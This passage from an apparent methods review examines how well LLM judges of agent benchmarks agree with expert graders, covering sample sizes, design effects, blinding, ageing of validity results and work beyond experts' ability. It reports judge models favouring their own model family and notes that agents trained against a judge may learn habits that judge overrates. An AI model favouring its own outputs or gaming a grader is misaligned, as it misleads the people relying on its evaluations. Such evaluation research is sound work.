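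The judges in the coding tasks couldn't run the patches, so the results may exaggerate the problem for judges that can. The tests are also an imperfect reference. In the study's customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check ignores, and experts might have agreed with the judge. Still, the AgentRewardBench result uses expert labels, and GDPval's grader also agreed with experts more closely on some models than on others, perhaps partly because of self-preference.

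The safest approach is therefore to have experts grade a new random sample for each agent, preferably on the same tasks. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows the benefit of matched cases in a comparison of prompts. An automatic scorer found that a more insistent prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 points. Correcting each prompt's rate separately gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to +20. Directly rating 300 matched pairs of responses gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2 to 12. (The reference raters were language models, so this supports the design more than the particular numbers.)

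When experts must label a fresh sample for each agent, the judge saves them less work than its low price suggests. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* used expert labels on 80 tasks to compare each pair of AgentRewardBench agents, and adding the judge with PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval by only 13%. On the coding tasks, the reduction was 5%. Two agents often get the same result on a task, so only the tasks where their results differ help show which agent is better, and the judge has to be right about those.

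## Practical limits of expert validity studies

Having experts grade every new agent would avoid many of these problems, but it is slow and expensive. GDPval used nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model across its 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work, and grading all seven took nearly 14,000 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is about $200,000 per model.

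BankerVerifierBench covers only 24 of BankerToolBench's 100 tasks because Dücker and colleagues had no budget to annotate more. Generating the 24 agent runs cost $14.36. The bankers' time was the expensive part, since two of them gave 4,928 verdicts in total. At two minutes per verdict, that would be about 164 hours.

### How much 50 items can show

Budgets like these explain why many validity studies are small. Suppose a judge matches the experts on 45 of 50 items. Its agreement is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%, so it may disagree with them anywhere from one time in five to one time in 25. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 385 items, because halving the width requires four times as many items.

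Error rates are even less certain, because each is calculated from only part of the sample. If experts failed 15 of the 50 items and the judge passed three of those, its false pass rate is 20%, with an interval from about 7% to 45%.

### Many criteria, few tasks

Studies with rubrics seem to escape this problem because every task supplies dozens of verdicts. But a judge's errors cluster within tasks, and the *design effect* measures how much this reduces the information in a sample:

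design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = number of verdicts / design effect

Here m is the number of criteria per task and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors within a task. BankerVerifierBench has 2,464 criteria in 24 tasks, or about 103 per task. With an illustrative ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is about 6.1 and the effective sample size is about 400. An error rate of 9% would then have a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if all the verdicts were independent.

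Adding criteria to each task soon stops helping. With 24 tasks and a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts on the same task, the effective sample cannot exceed 24 / 0.05 = 480 independent verdicts, however long the rubrics are. If the bankers had instead graded a random quarter of each rubric on 96 tasks, the same number of verdicts would have been worth about 1,100 independent ones. They would also have had to open four times as many sets of files, so the gain for the same money would be smaller than this comparison suggests.

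The formula also applies to repeated grades. If the nine comparisons for a GDPval task have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons provide as much information as about 580 independent ones. With one expert per attempt instead of three, 660 comparisons would provide as much as about 410. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% would grow only from 4.1 to 4.8 points, at a third of the cost. Researchers would still need a second expert on part of the sample to measure agreement between experts.

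Researchers have to estimate the real correlation from their data. Resampling whole tasks, as Dücker and colleagues do, accounts for it without a separate estimate. But the study has only one run per task, so resampling can't show how the judge would perform on other runs of the same tasks.

### What four short validations establish

Many benchmark papers validate their judge in a page or less. Four from 2026 show what such a short validation can and can't support. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) grades both the outcome of a run and every turn in it, where a turn is one round of reasoning and action. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents that must infer a user's preferences or ask about them. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the checks of existing benchmarks as plain-language subgoals, which a judge marks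 as achieved or not. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to review whole coding sessions.

| Benchmark or framework | Human graders and sample | Blinding described | Human–human agreement | Judge–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawTrack | Three professionals, all scoring the same 50 turns from 25 tasks | None | Kappa 0.874 | Kappa 0.851 |
| iPrefBench | Two annotators of unstated background, with 50 different runs each | None | Impossible to calculate | 97.0% of runs (kappa 0.94); 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) |
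| Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose | Annotators of unstated number and background; 20 samples with 73 subgoals in the check of a GPT-5 agent | None | Not reported | Kappa 0.84 and 0.92 on two datasets |
| AgentLens | The developers' own annotators, in small informal comparisons | None | No figures | No figures |

ClawTrack has the strongest design of the four. The professionals had backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing, and they practised on five other turns first. The result supports the claim that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores single turns much as professionals do when they use the same rubric. It doesn't validate the separate outcome score, which measures whether the agent completed the task.

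Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge performs comparably to an individual annotator, but they compared it with the average of three people, which is steadier than any one person's score. A fourth professional would probably have agreed more closely with that average than with a single colleague, so the judge may be further from human level than 0.851 and 0.874 suggest. The annotators also scored in steps of 0.2, while the judge's published scores include values such as 0.5 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues must have rounded the judge's scores before calculating kappa, but they don't explain how.

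Small biases could matter a lot in ClawTrack because a run passes only if its average process score is at least 0.60, and most models average between 0.55 and 0.67. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote most of the rubrics and has the highest average process score on the tasks without images or video. It may deserve that score, but the study doesn't break down the 50 turns by agent, so its results can't rule out self-preference.

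The main weakness in iPrefBench is that no run was graded by both annotators. Ning and colleagues can fairly claim that the judge, when given the user's intended choices, usually matches one person's reading of a short rubric, though 97 matches in 100 runs give a confidence interval of about 91% to 99% for the agreement rate. With the same 100 gradings, the two annotators could have covered 80 runs, with 20 of them graded by both.

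The annotators in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* could mark a subgoal as ambiguous. Chong and colleagues counted every such mark as agreement with the judge and don't report how many there were. If, for example, four of the 42 subgoals from airline tasks were marked ambiguous and the judge disagreed with the annotators on three others, agreement would be 93% under their rule, 92% with the ambiguous cases excluded, and 83% with them counted as disagreements.

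The judge in that study reads a log of the run and can't inspect the database. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss a change that doesn't appear in the log. An annotator who reads the same log will miss it too, so the high kappas are stronger evidence that the judge interprets the log correctly than that it is right about what the agent changed.

In early comparisons, Podivilov and colleagues had the impression that the judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but they don't consider this conclusive and leave a formal study for later. They also found that the benchmark's overall scores mostly fit developers' impressions of the agents. This match is partly circular because the developers formed their impressions from the judge's reports.

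The published checks in AgentLens concern reliability and bias. Five repeated evaluations of one agent gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of sessions by agents built on those two models, they chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each judge favoured its own model family in 18% of comparisons and the other's in 5%. This is evidence of self-preference, but without expert grades it can't show which judge was right more often.

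### Defects that experts miss

A larger budget would fix most of these weaknesses, but long runs would still be hard to read. Podivilov and colleagues report, from impression rather than measurement, that grading coding sessions by hand is exhausting and error-prone, because each one requires reading a lengthy record and applying a multi-page rubric. Rosset and colleagues point out that in computer-use runs, a failure may show only briefly in one screenshot among many. If an expert misses it and the judge catches it, the study will wrongly count the judge's correct verdict as a false fail.

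Researchers can measure how often experts miss errors by planting errors in sound work, as Periasami and colleagues did for vision judges, and counting how many the experts find. None of the four studies in the table tested its human graders this way. If experts found 24 of 30 planted errors, their miss rate would be 20%, with an interval from about 10% to 37%. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that agents make, since experts may notice an obviously wrong total much more easily than a subtly wrong formula.

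Comparing two experts' independent lists of defects gives another estimate of how many defects experts miss. Suppose one expert finds 20 defects in a set of workbooks, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The first expert found two thirds of the second's defects, so the first expert's 20 are probably about two thirds of all the defects, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists contain 26 different defects, so about four are on neither. The true total is higher if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

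Two precautions cost almost nothing. Experts can grade in short sessions, and a random order keeps tiredness from consistently helping whichever agent comes last.

### The judge's reasoning and the agents' style

The changed grades in CUAVerifierBench could mean that the verifier's reasoning corrected the annotators or that it swayed them. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by turning the judge's argument into a factual question. For example, they could ask another expert whether a cheaper listing appears in a certain screenshot, without revealing the verdict or why the listing matters. They should also ask about evidence against the judge's verdict, or all the corrections will favour the judge.

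A model's style can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden. In GDPval, for example, Claude often used the first person. Some identifying traits are also defects. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers changed its prompt. Removing the squares before grading would have made the model harder to identify, but it would also have hidden a fault that any client would see.

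Researchers can check the blinding by asking experts, after grading, which agent they think produced the work. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If the guesses are often right, one group of experts could grade the content in a common format while another grades the layout of the original files. None of the studies discussed in this section reports either step, so it is unclear how much recognizing the agent affects the grades.

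### How validity results age

A validity result describes one judge grading particular agents at a particular time. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, the judge was always GPT-4.1, yet its kappa with humans ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across four agents and two datasets. On both datasets, kappa was lowest when the agent was also GPT-4.1. Self-preference might explain this, but each check used only nine or ten samples, and kappa doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient.

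Results also depend on the model used as the judge. Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf with eight models, and its F1 on the unmet criteria ranged from 0.719 to 0.895. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.4, so a newer model isn't always a better judge.

Training can make an expert validity result out of date even faster. Wu and colleagues used ClawTrack's process judge to select training examples for three small models, then evaluated those models with the same judge. The largest model's average process score rose to 0.569, compared with 0.407 when they trained it on randomly chosen successful runs. Its outcome score also improved, from 0.551 to 0.637, so it probably learned something useful. But it may also have learned habits that this judge scores higher than experts would. Wu and colleagues report no separate expert-check result for the trained models.

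It makes sense to give each validity result an expiry date and list the changes that would end it early, such as a new judge model, a reworded prompt or an agent stronger than any in the study. Researchers can test a new judge on work that experts have already graded, and a pass over BankerVerifierBench with Gandalf cost between $6 and $50. Checking a judge on a new agent's work costs much more, because experts have to grade that work.

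A small fresh sample can help researchers decide when to repeat a full validity study. Suppose a judge agreed with experts on 90% of items in the original study, and researchers repeat the study if the judge matches experts on fewer than 50 of 60 new items. If agreement has fallen to 75%, they have about a 91% chance of repeating the study. If it has fallen only to 85%, the chance is about 28%. If it hasn't changed, there is a 3% chance that they repeat the study unnecessarily. A sample of 60 items is therefore enough to detect a large drop in agreement, but it would usually miss a small one.

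### Work that is better than the experts' own

Expert grades are a good reference only when experts can recognise good work. Suppose an agent excludes sales between two branches of the same company from total revenue, because counting them would inflate it. An accountant who doesn't notice the internal sales will get a higher total and mark the agent's correct workbook as wrong.

Ranking judges by their agreement with an expert who makes mistakes can put the worse judge first. Suppose the expert grades 80% of workbooks correctly. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the expert's, agrees with the expert on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of workbooks. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the expert agrees on 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

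Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit because stronger models could replace the human professionals as the baseline. That would keep the win rate from reaching its maximum, but people would still have to decide which of two superhuman deliverables is better.

The best available reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it. The accountant may not have thought to look for internal sales, but can confirm them once someone points to the rows. Benchmark builders can therefore give experts more time, a reference solution and tools for recalculation, and have them check specific claims instead of judging the work by their overall impression. For example, one model could list possible flaws in the work, another could generate rebuttals, and the experts could check each disputed fact. Experts in the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark agreed almost unanimously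 on narrow criteria, which suggests that people can check such claims consistently, but they were not grading work beyond their own ability.

Researchers could test this reply on tasks whose answers they know and the experts don't. They would give the experts some deliverables that are better than the experts could produce and others that are subtly wrong, then measure how often the experts can tell the two apart with and without help. This test requires an answer from another source, such as a simulation or a later event, so it offers little help with a business strategy, where even the best specialists may never learn whether a different plan would have done better.

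### Approval on reading and success in use

Even skilled experts usually judge work before anyone has used it. GDPval's tasks take professionals seven hours on average, while an expert grader spends a little over an hour on each comparison. In that time, the grader can check the figures and presentation of a sales workbook, but might not discover that the formulas break when somebody adds next month's data. In METR's study, maintainers decided whether to merge patches, but nobody tracked how those patches performed in use.

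Patwardhan and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring actual use when they estimate how much time and money models could save. In their main scenario, a professional reviews the model's work, asks for another attempt if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task alone if necessary. The estimate therefore includes the time and money spent on rejected work. But they calculate it from expert grades and task times, so it leaves out errors that surface only after a professional has accepted the work.

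A direct test would track deliverables after acceptance. For the sales task, researchers could record how long the analyst spent on repairs, whether the manager sent the memo back, and whether anyone corrected the figures in the next three months. They could then check whether the judge's score predicted these outcomes better than the experts' grades did.

There is little evidence of this kind yet. One example is AgentLens, a benchmark that Podivilov and colleagues use to test new versions of their own coding assistant. In one comparison of two versions, the judge flagged a crash that was barely visible in the final answer, and the developers traced it to a real fault in how the software ran several tools at once. This confirms one useful warning, but the users in those sessions were simulated, and a single case can't show how often the judge's warnings are right.

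Follow-up studies can be imprecise and slow. If five of 100 accepted workbooks cause trouble, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 11%, and the agents may be out of date by the time the results arrive. A careful analyst may also repair defects without recording them, which makes the original work look better than it was. Because people normally use only approved work, follow-up can reveal false passes but not false fails. To find false fails, researchers would also have to try out a random sample of the rejected work in a setting where mistakes do little harm.
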